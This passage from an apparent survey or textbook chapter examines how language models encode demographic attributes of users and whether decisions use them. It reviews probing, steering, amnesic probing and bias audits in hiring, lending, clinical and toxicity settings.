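Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on stated facts may not work on ordinary conversations. They collected about 58,000 conversations and asked three models multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of each user, from gender and income to mood and trust in AI. They used the models' answers as labels, so the probes' task was to predict the model's answer about the user, which could be wrong.

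They compared probes trained on these conversations with probes trained on artificial messages that gave a cue, such as a stated gender, before an unrelated request. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible value, and the ranges cover the three models.

| Training data | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
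| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The attributes had between two and six possible values, so random guessing would score about 0.34 if the values were equally common. The probes trained on stated cues therefore did little better than chance on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a stated attribute differently from an inferred one.

The test may exaggerate the difference for two reasons. First, it scored the artificial messages against the answer in the cue, but the natural ones against the model's own guess, which may be unreliable. Second, more than half of the "natural" messages were adversarial prompts from a dataset for testing chatbots' safety, and their writers would have little reason to reveal their education or income. The result is still a reason for caution about the experiments with names and jobs, because those used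 short messages built around a single cue. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave open whether their findings extend to ordinary conversations.

To get a representation that worked for both reading and steering, Holmov and colleagues used two copies of the same model. The first copy reads the conversation, and a matrix A compresses its hidden state h into a vector v of 128 numbers:

v = Ah

The second copy receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix B turns v into a vector that the program adds to the second copy's hidden state, so all of that copy's information about the particular user comes through v. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the second copy's answers resemble those the model gives when it is given the conversation.

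In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through v produced the 78% flip rate, while an edit of the same size to the original hidden state produced only 21%. A direction that is good for reading an attribute may therefore be poor for changing it, and failed steering does not prove that the attribute has no effect.

Asking a chatbot about the user can give very different results from using a probe. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), researchers asked three models for the race of users whose prompts contained cues that they were Black. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" more than 99% of the time when the user had stated their race. When the only cue was a name, the rates were 5% to 11% for Llama and 9% to 36% for GPT-5.2. When the cue was conversational context, all three models answered "Black" less than 2% of the time.

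These low rates would be compatible with an AUC of 0.984 for surnames even if the models and prompts were the same. Suppose a model gives every user with a typically Black surname a 30% probability of being Black, and everyone else 10%. The AUC is 1, because every user in the first group scores higher than every user in the second. But if the model has to choose one race for each user, it answers "White" for all of them, so its answers don't show the difference encoded in its hidden states.

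Probes and multiple-choice questions also cover only the attributes that researchers thought to ask about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require researchers to choose attributes in advance. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The descriptions sometimes included a user's gender or occupation.

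An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that, well before the first Russian word, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in other languages. The descriptions can contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

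### Why a low score does not show absence

Probes for demographics often do poorly on real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), for example, reports macro F1 scores of at most about 0.40 with all groups included and about 0.70 with two balanced groups. Low scores do not necessarily mean that the models have hardly any information about their users.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out how a probe's score depends on the share of texts that contain any demographic cue, which they call α. Suppose a probe separates texts with cues perfectly and gives texts without cues a score halfway between the groups. To calculate the AUC, pick one text at random from each group. With probability α², both contain a cue and the probe ranks them correctly. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one does, and the probe still ranks them correctly. With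 probability (1 − α)², neither does, and the ranking is a coin toss. So

AUC = α² + 2α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²/2

If every text has a cue, the AUC is 1. If three in ten do, it is 0.755, and if one in ten does, it is 0.595. The model and the probe are the same in all three cases. When the groups overlap, the scores are lower still. Hai and Li replace the first two terms with

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2))

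where s is the distance between the groups' centres, measured in units of the spread within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the formula on six open-weight models and four kinds of bias. From one measurement of s on texts that all contained cues, it predicted how the AUC would fall as cues became rarer.

More powerful probes cannot overcome this limit, because a text without a cue contains nothing for them to detect. They can help with a second problem that Hai and Li describe, which affects only linear probes. If the hidden states lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere, two groups may be far apart along the surface, but a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter.

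A probe's score can fall because the data have become less informative, even if the network's representation is no worse. Garg's ceiling helps distinguish these cases by measuring the highest score the data allow. In an experiment with artificial data, a probe's score (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score reflected less informative data.

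Sample size matters too. Hai and Li calculate the smallest share of texts with cues that a test can reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of texts, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm or a missed effect. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they add up to about 2.49. If s is 1, an audit of 100 texts can detect the attribute only if about half of them contain cues. With 400 texts, about a quarter is enough.

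Hai and Li describe an auditor who runs three tests on the same model. The AUC is 1.0 on sentences that all mention gender, 0.70 on a realistic collection, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with few cues. The third score is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They advise the auditor to report that the third test was underpowered rather than that the model is unbiased.

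## Stored information and information the model uses

The third of the four claims is that the decision uses the stored attribute. To test this, researchers have to change something, such as the name on an application or the numbers in a hidden state, and see whether the decision changes.

### A causal definition of use

Let h be the hidden state for an application and c(h) the decision. Let h[z→z′] be the same hidden state with the stored attribute changed from z to z′ and everything else left as it was. The decision uses the attribute for this applicant if

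c(h[z→z′]) ≠ c(h)

The definition also works for the score behind a decision, which can use an attribute even when the outcome stays the same.

In the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, let b be bookkeeping experience and let g be +1 for women and −1 for men. If the system accepts applicants whose b is above 1, changing g never changes a decision. If it accepts those for whom b − g/2 is above 1, a man needs a b above 0.5 and a woman needs one above 1.5, so gender determines the outcome for anyone whose b is between those values. A probe that reads g is 100% accurate in both cases.

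Real hidden states have no single number for gender, so it is hard to edit gender while keeping everything else fixed. Oluchi Brennan's role as a netball captain is a clue to her gender, but it may also be evidence of leadership, and an edit that removes the information about gender could also remove the evidence of leadership.

### Three tests and what they can show

Researchers can change the input, remove a direction from the hidden states, or add one. The table shows what would happen to a man and a woman, both with b = 1.2, under three possible systems. Setting g to 0 corresponds to removing the gender direction, and adding 20 to g corresponds to strong steering.

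| System | Accepts if | Unchanged | Genders swapped | g set to 0 | 20 added to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | b > 1 | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both accepted |
| Uses gender | b − g/2 > 1 | Only the man accepted | Only the woman accepted | Both accepted | Both rejected |
| Dormant penalty | b − max(0, g − 5) > 1 | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both rejected |

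The dormant penalty applies only when g is above 5, which never happens with a real applicant, so the system treats men and women alike. Steering that pushes g above 5 makes the system reject applicants of both sexes.

Changing the input, as in a matched-pair audit, shows whether a cue affects decisions in ordinary use, but not why. A name can suggest class or age as well as race, and a model may react to a name for reasons unrelated to any of them. A negative result applies only to the cue the researchers changed, so a model unaffected by names could still be affected by dialect.

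Removing a direction tests whether the decision depends on the information at that point in the model. If the decision changes, the edit may have damaged something else too. If it doesn't, a copy of the information may survive elsewhere, or an earlier layer may already have used it.

Adding a direction to a model's hidden states tests what the model would do if those states were different. Chen and colleagues edited chatbots' representations of their users in this way. A related test, activation patching, copies part of the hidden state from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another that differs in the attribute. Barez and colleagues explain that removing information shows whether the output changes without it, whereas patching shows whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

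### Amnesic probing

The removal test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe to predict a property and then remove the direction w that the probe uses:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If w points along the gender axis of the two-number example, removing its direction turns (1.2, 1) into (1.2, 0). They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they pass the edited hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how much its performance changes. The procedure can also be used to reduce bias, but here they use it only for measurement.

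Any edit can hurt a model's performance, so they compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the removed property back as a separate input and retrained the output layer. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop.

One study tested grammatical properties in BERT by measuring how well the model predicted words. Before any information was removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input.

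| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
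| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end well, but removing this information did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden states. That leaves little information of any kind, and removing as many random directions was almost as harmful.

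Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much that property matters for word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries does show that a model can encode information without using it at a later stage. The edit came just before the output, so BERT may have used the phrase boundaries earlier.

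Whether a model uses stored information also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to between 56.2% and 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Similarly, a hiring model could use gender when it recommends a salary but not when it summarises a CV.

### Mortgage applications that differ only in the name

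In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England applied two of the three tests to mortgage decisions. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people. The names came from two lists of 15. The main model was Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model with 48 layers. The software allowed it to answer only "A" for approval or "B" for denial.

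Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It made the same decision for both applications in 1,478 pairs, approved only the one with the White-associated name in 12, and approved only the one with the Black-associated name in 10. The gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.83). If the pairs are independent, a 95% confidence interval excludes any gap above about 0.75 percentage points in favour of White-associated names. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B", a measure of the model's confidence, was also about the same for both groups.

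Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the hidden states at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the two applications in a pair:

μ = average of (h with Black-associated name − h with White-associated name)

The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race from layer to layer and suppresses it at the end. But μ was about 1% of the size of the hidden state both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so much of its growth may reflect growth in the hidden states as a whole. The drop at the end could also come from Gemma 3 rescaling its hidden states just before the output.

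To find out whether μ could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the hidden states:

h′ = h ± αμ

A plus sign moves an application towards the average for Black-associated names, and a minus sign moves it towards the average for White-associated names. The multiplier α ranged from 5 to 40. The experiment used 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

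When the researchers added μ in layers 18 to 24 with α set to 40, moving the 32 approved applications with White-associated names towards the Black average changed nearly all of them to denials. Moving approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average had much less effect. Denied applications rarely became approvals when moved in either direction.

Steering in the late layers did little, even though μ was longest there. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore took μ from the late layers and added it at layer 24. With μ from layer 46, a multiplier of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late differences contain information relevant to the decision. But the late vectors are longer, so a multiplier of 10 does not necessarily mean a weaker intervention.

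Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved both groups at similar rates, and μ grew through the layers in both. In Qwen, however, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. If the one-way effect came from a prejudice common in training text, it would probably run in the same direction in both models. In Llama, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. In the layers most sensitive to steering, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model was no longer following its instructions.

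### Possible influence and actual influence

The reversals in Gemma may be a poor guide to how it handles real applications. Since μ was about 1% of the size of the hidden state, a multiplier of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the state. Swapping a name changes the hidden state by one μ on average, and the smallest vector added in the experiment was five times that. In the matched applications, where the change was only that of a name swap, 22 of 1,500 pairs received different decisions, almost evenly split between the two groups.

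*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside the range a model naturally produces. This shift can be harmless if later layers ignore the directions in which the states moved. It can also activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary use, while still producing the behaviour the researchers predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the two cases are hard to tell apart in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which successful interventions worked for the right reason.

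The dormant-penalty system in the earlier table shows how misleading this could be. It treats every real man and woman alike, yet it shows the same one-way pattern as Gemma. Adding 20 to g makes it reject applicants it would have accepted, but subtracting 20 changes nothing, and applicants it had rejected stay rejected either way.

Tripathy and Buckmann reply with a placebo test. They calculated difference vectors from pairs of names associated with the same racial group and steered the model with those instead. These vectors were much shorter, and steering with them reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that Gemma's hidden states distinguish the two groups of names, because random differences between names would mostly cancel out in the average. The test does not answer the objection about size, because multiplying a shorter vector by the same number makes a smaller change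 to the hidden states, and the paper reports no test in which the placebo vectors were scaled up to the length of μ.

A better control in the experiment is pushing approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average, using a vector of the same length. This reversed far fewer decisions, so a large disturbance alone is not enough to produce a denial, and the direction matters. But this control can't rule out a dormant pathway, because such a pathway may also depend on direction.

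A more direct check is to compare the steered states with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions on Gemma 3 in a different task. The steered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within 10% of them, similar to the natural variation between prompts. Among pairs of natural states, 95% had a similarity of at least 0.997. Adding a vector 40% as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it would lower the similarity to 0.93. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the strongest steering in the mortgage experiment changed the hidden states much more than any name could.

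The experiment therefore shows that Gemma encodes information associated with race, which could affect its decisions if something amplified it. Further training might amplify it. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a little retraining, explicitly aimed at denying applicants with Black-associated names, was enough to make the model discriminate. But a model can learn to discriminate on any information it encodes, so this is evidence that the information is available, not that the original model was prejudiced.

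### Gendered phrasing and signed names

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared two cues to a user's gender. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used phrasing that earlier research had associated with women, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct, in line with research on men's writing. Four models then answered both versions.

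The phrasing associated with women generally led to simpler and less formal documents, although the effects varied by model and were weakest for resignation letters. The researchers also added an instruction to sign the document with a typically female or male name. The table shows the results for job applications. A higher reading-ease score means simpler text, and the school grade estimates the years of US schooling needed to read it.

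| Phrasing of the request | Name | Reading ease | School grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with women | Female | 34.2 | 13.4 |
| Associated with women | Male | 34.4 | 13.2 |
| Associated with men | Female | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Associated with men | Male | 30.4 | 13.7 |

Phrasing changed reading ease by about three or four points, while the name had no significant effect on any measure. A probe could still predict the gender of the name from hidden states with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance, and could predict the phrasing with 98.8% accuracy.

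The study doesn't show that any single model encodes this information without using it, although the combined results look like a clear case of this. The probes used Llama-3.2-3B, while the results for names appear to come from GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender, but given their results for names, it is more likely that the models respond to the phrasing itself. If a model wrote more simply because it inferred that the user was a woman, a female name should have had a similar effect. The researchers found that imitation of the request's complexity explained no more than 34% of the variation in any measure of the answers' complexity. But a model can react to hedging in other ways, for example by treating a tentative request as less formal.

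The rewriting may also have exaggerated the effect. Human raters scored the versions with phrasing associated with women an average of 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the more direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. If the effect holds for natural writing, women who hedge more would receive simpler documents on average, even though the model does not use their gender.

Van Koevering and Field steered Llama along the phrasing direction. A moderate push towards the style associated with women produced more hedging, but doubling it produced meaningless repetition. The range in which steering changes the style without making the output incoherent can be narrow.

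### Neurons that respond to race

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, edited individual neurons, which are units in the small network within each layer. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. They trained probes for race and ethnicity, then looked in the last four layers for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as a probe. From these, they selected the neurons that made words such as "Asian" or "African" more likely.

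The neurons were tested on sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's race, for instance by mentioning a language or country of birth. Three models had to choose between White, Black or African American, and Asian. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. This was also Qwen2.5-7B's most common error, with 27 cases, while Mistral-7B's was labelling White patients as Black, with 16.

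Hu and colleagues then made the neurons linked to the wrong answer strongly suppress it. When they identified those neurons from explicit mentions of race, this corrected all the errors in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Suppression four times as strong made Qwen give unusable answers 63% of the time.

A neuron's activity, like a probe's accuracy, does not reliably show whether the model uses the information. In Llama, neurons found from indirect clues to Asian ethnicity were consistently active when the model made its mistakes. Neurons found from explicit mentions had negative average activation, yet editing them changed more answers.

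The success of the edits is less surprising because Hu and colleagues had selected neurons that promote words such as "Asian", and the task was to choose between racial labels. The edits therefore came close to blocking the wrong answer directly. A model would also be expected to use information about race when asked to guess a patient's race. The researchers did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

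### Race, gender and apparent expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a step between demographics and decisions. They compared hidden states for sentences in which users said they were experts with hidden states for sentences in which users said they were beginners. The difference gave a direction for expertise, and a hidden state's position along it gave an expertise score.

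They then gave three models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, adding a phrase such as "I'm a woman". Race and gender shifted the expertise score, but not consistently. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave relatively high scores to Black and Hispanic users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly at all with race or gender.

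Steering along the expertise direction did change the reading level. A user's race could therefore shift the score, and a shift in the score could change the answer, but race had almost no visible effect on the answer. This isn't contradictory. If the relationships are roughly linear, then

effect of race through the score = shift in score due to race × change in answer per unit of score

If a demographic label shifts the score only slightly, the resulting change in the answer may be too small to detect. Steering reveals the link between score and answer because it moves the score much further than a label does.

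In a second experiment, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. The researchers used 111 CVs and changed the names to suggest different races and genders. The table shows how steering changed the share of candidates that each model would hire.

| Model | Steered towards beginner | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
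| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, they ranged from 76.6% for White women to 80.2% for White men. Fuentes and Mueller write that the models' internal signals differed between groups, but their appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores either. The hiring experiment is therefore not evidence of a hidden demographic bias.

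Llama's hiring decisions illustrate the gap between how much stored information can influence a model and how much it normally does. Researchers cut Llama's hiring rate by more than half by steering its expertise score towards "beginner". Without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores on average than the ones it hired (0.17 against 0.16). Only 21 of the 444 decisions were rejections, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Llama normally hired people because they scored higher on expertise.

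## Decisions by classifiers trained on language model representations

When an engineer trains a classifier on a language model's representations, the training labels largely determine how the classifier uses the demographic information those representations encode. If the classifier accepts only people who score above a cut-off, small differences in score between groups can lead to large differences in acceptance rates.

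### A hiring example with a cut-off

Suppose an employer's records contain equal numbers of qualified applicants from groups A and B, and the employer hired 60% of those from A and 40% of those from B. An engineer deletes the group field and trains a classifier on a language model's representations of the records to predict who was hired. The representations still reveal an applicant's group with 90% accuracy, whether or not the applicant is qualified.

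Of the qualified applicants who look like members of A, 90% are from A and 10% are from B. The employer therefore hired 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of them, and 42% of those who look like members of B. A classifier that fits past hiring as closely as possible gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.58 if they look like a member of A and 0.42 if they look like a member of B.

The average score is 0.564 for qualified applicants from A and 0.436 for those from B. This 12.8-point difference is smaller than the 20-point gap in past hiring. But if the employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts 90% of the qualified applicants from A and 10% of those from B.

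If a is the accuracy with which the representation reveals the group, and d is the gap in past hiring, then

difference in average scores = (2a − 1)² d

difference in acceptance rates = 2a − 1

The table compares this case with an accuracy of 64.5%, which is how well Elazar and Goldberg's attacker recovered race from their sentiment classifier.

| Accuracy | Possible scores | Difference in average scores | Qualified A accepted | Qualified B accepted |
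|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.58 or 0.42 | 12.8 points | 90% | 10% |
| 64.5% | 0.529 or 0.471 | 1.7 points | 64.5% | 35.5% |

In the second case, an auditor who compared average scores would find almost nothing, although the acceptance rates differ by 29 points.

The example assumes that the clue to group membership takes only two values and is equally accurate for both groups, and that past hiring depended on applicants' real group, not on the clue. It also assumes that the cut-off falls between the two scores (at 0.4 the employer would accept all the qualified applicants, and at 0.6 none). Most importantly, it assumes that nothing else distinguishes one qualified applicant from another. If other differences, unrelated to group, spread applicants' scores around each of the two original scores in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap in acceptance falls from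 80 points to 46 in the first case and from 29 to about 7 in the second.

Changing the past hiring rates changes the outcome even if the representation stays the same. If the employer had hired half of each group, every qualified applicant would score 0.5, and the group information would not improve the classifier's predictions. The classifier would favour B if the employer had done so. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes biased hiring data and a model's ability to tell men from women as two necessary conditions for a biased system. Both are necessary in this example, but classifiers trained on accurate labels can also treat groups unequally.

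### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which stated the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They represented the text in three ways: a record of which words occurred, an average of word embeddings, and a recurrent network. For each occupation they measured the true positive rate, the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labeled correctly.

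Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-based classifier identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female surgeons, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it identified. If a second system with the same rates then screened those surgeons, the share would fall to 9.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated such repeated screening and found that gender imbalances in occupations grew.

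The researchers also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". This narrowed the gaps with little effect on overall accuracy, but women still tended to have lower true positive rates than men in occupations where they were a minority. The table shows the correlation between women's share of an occupation and their true positive rate minus men's. The last column shows how many predictions changed when the researchers removed first names and swapped the other gender words.

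| Representation | Correlation with gender words | Correlation without them | Predictions changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The labels in this experiment were people's stated occupations, not an employer's possibly biased choices. A classifier can still make more mistakes about women because gender helps predict occupation. If a biography could describe either a physician or a surgeon, and women are rarer among surgeons, a hint that the person is a woman makes "physician" the better guess. Using this hint improves average accuracy but produces more errors about female surgeons.

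The swapping test shows that the classifiers used explicit gender words when they had them. It is less clear what caused the gaps that remained after those words were deleted. The classifiers may have inferred gender from the remaining text, since other classifiers could still predict it from the edited biographies with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. But men and women may also specialise in different parts of the same occupation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that had learned only what a typical surgeon's biography contains might then miss more women than men without inferring anyone's gender.

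More recent studies have given the same task to general-purpose models through prompts. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 correctly identified the occupations of 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men. Compared with this overall gap of 7.2 points, the gaps within individual occupations were much larger, with a root mean square of 28.5 points (a kind of average that ignores direction and gives large gaps extra weight). The test used a reduced version of the dataset, so some of the gaps in rarer occupations may be due to chance.

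A small gap can also come from a bad classifier. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models on 30,000 of the biographies and compared the mix of occupations each model predicted for men and for women. The gap was 28.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 13.3% for SmolLM2-1.7B. But SmolLM2-1.7B was right 28.7% of the time, and always answering "professor" would have been right 30% of the time, with no gap. The measure is a form of demographic parity, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because the men and women in the biographies have different mixes of occupations.

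### Dialect and toxicity classifiers

Online platforms find abusive posts using classifiers trained on posts that people have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using the model behind the DIAL corpus. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to have labelled it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

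Sap and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on each collection. The first network wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Overall accuracy did not reflect this disparity, since the first network classified 94.3% of all tweets in African American English correctly but only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. This is presumably because annotators had labelled most of the former offensive and the network did the same.

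These error rates may be too low because they cover only tweets that annotators considered inoffensive. If an annotator mislabelled a harmless tweet as offensive and the network flagged it too, the network's answer counted as correct.

Since the dialect estimates came from the tweets' words, Sap and colleagues also tested the networks on tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race. The first network gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by White authors. The comparison relies on the two groups' tweets being equally offensive on average, which the researchers did not test.

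Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets in an experiment to find out how the labels had become biased. Without extra information, the workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when they were told the likely dialect and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the tweets were the same in every condition, so the labels depended partly on what the workers knew about the author.

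In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all the classifiers tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three sentiment tools on social media posts and transcribed interviews. Most were biased against expressions from African American English.

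### Clinical notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a version of BERT on hospital notes and froze it. They trained classifiers on its representations, along with patients' age and severity scores, for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or identifying a disease. For each task, they compared recall (the true positive rate) between groups of patients.

Recall differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, favouring men in eight. It differed significantly for Hispanic patients in seven tasks, always to their disadvantage. Differences were most common between insurance groups. Recall for patients on Medicare, the US public scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, differed significantly from recall for other patients in 33 tasks, favouring Medicare patients in 28.

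About three of the 57 comparisons would be significant by chance, but many of the differences between ethnic groups and between insurance types remained significant after correction for this. The differences do not establish that the classifiers used a patient's gender or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for example, that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make each illness harder to identify. The diagnoses used to score the classifiers also came from billing codes, which may be biased.

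Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied what could happen if past treatment was unequal. They first removed explicit references to race from nursing notes at two US hospitals. Classifiers could still distinguish Black from White patients, with an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. The clues included medical conditions such as sickle-cell disease and asthma, but some may reflect unequal care. For example, words for bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses were less likely to notice these signs on darker skin. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race still left an AUC of 0.73 at the first hospital.

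The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from the edited notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and Adam and colleagues conclude that human supervisors could not tell if a model was relying on race. But the physicians' accuracy can't be fairly compared with the classifiers'. The researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four it had classified incorrectly and two it had classified with low confidence, so that model would also have been right about half the time. The physicians also saw only one note per patient, whereas the best classifiers used all of a patient's notes.

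For the treatment experiment, Adam and colleagues took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly assigned half of them a condition that needed treatment. They invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients and trained a classifier to reproduce them from the condition and the edited notes. A 10-point gap in the invented decisions led to a gap of about 3 points in the classifier's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points.

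The classifier therefore passed on about a third of the bias, whereas the cut-off in the hiring example multiplied it by four. One likely reason is that most eligible patients in both groups received treatment. In the 10-point case, the rates were 80% for White patients and 70% for Black patients, so a cut-off at 0.5 would be below the typical scores of both groups. If a language model's representations reveal race more accurately than the word counts used in this experiment, a classifier trained on them could pass on more of the bias.

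### Ranking CVs by similarity

Some recruitment systems rank applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description, without using a classifier trained on past hiring. An embedding model, a language model trained to turn a whole text into one vector, encodes the job description and each CV, and the system ranks the CVs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the job description's. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) points out that any demographic association in those vectors can affect every ranking before the employer applies any rules.

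Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models on 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of each CV, all with the surname Williams, and selected the top 10% for each job. For each model and occupation, they then tested whether the groups made up equal shares of the selected CVs.

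White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When Wilson and Caliskan compared only men's names, the White-associated ones had an advantage in every test.

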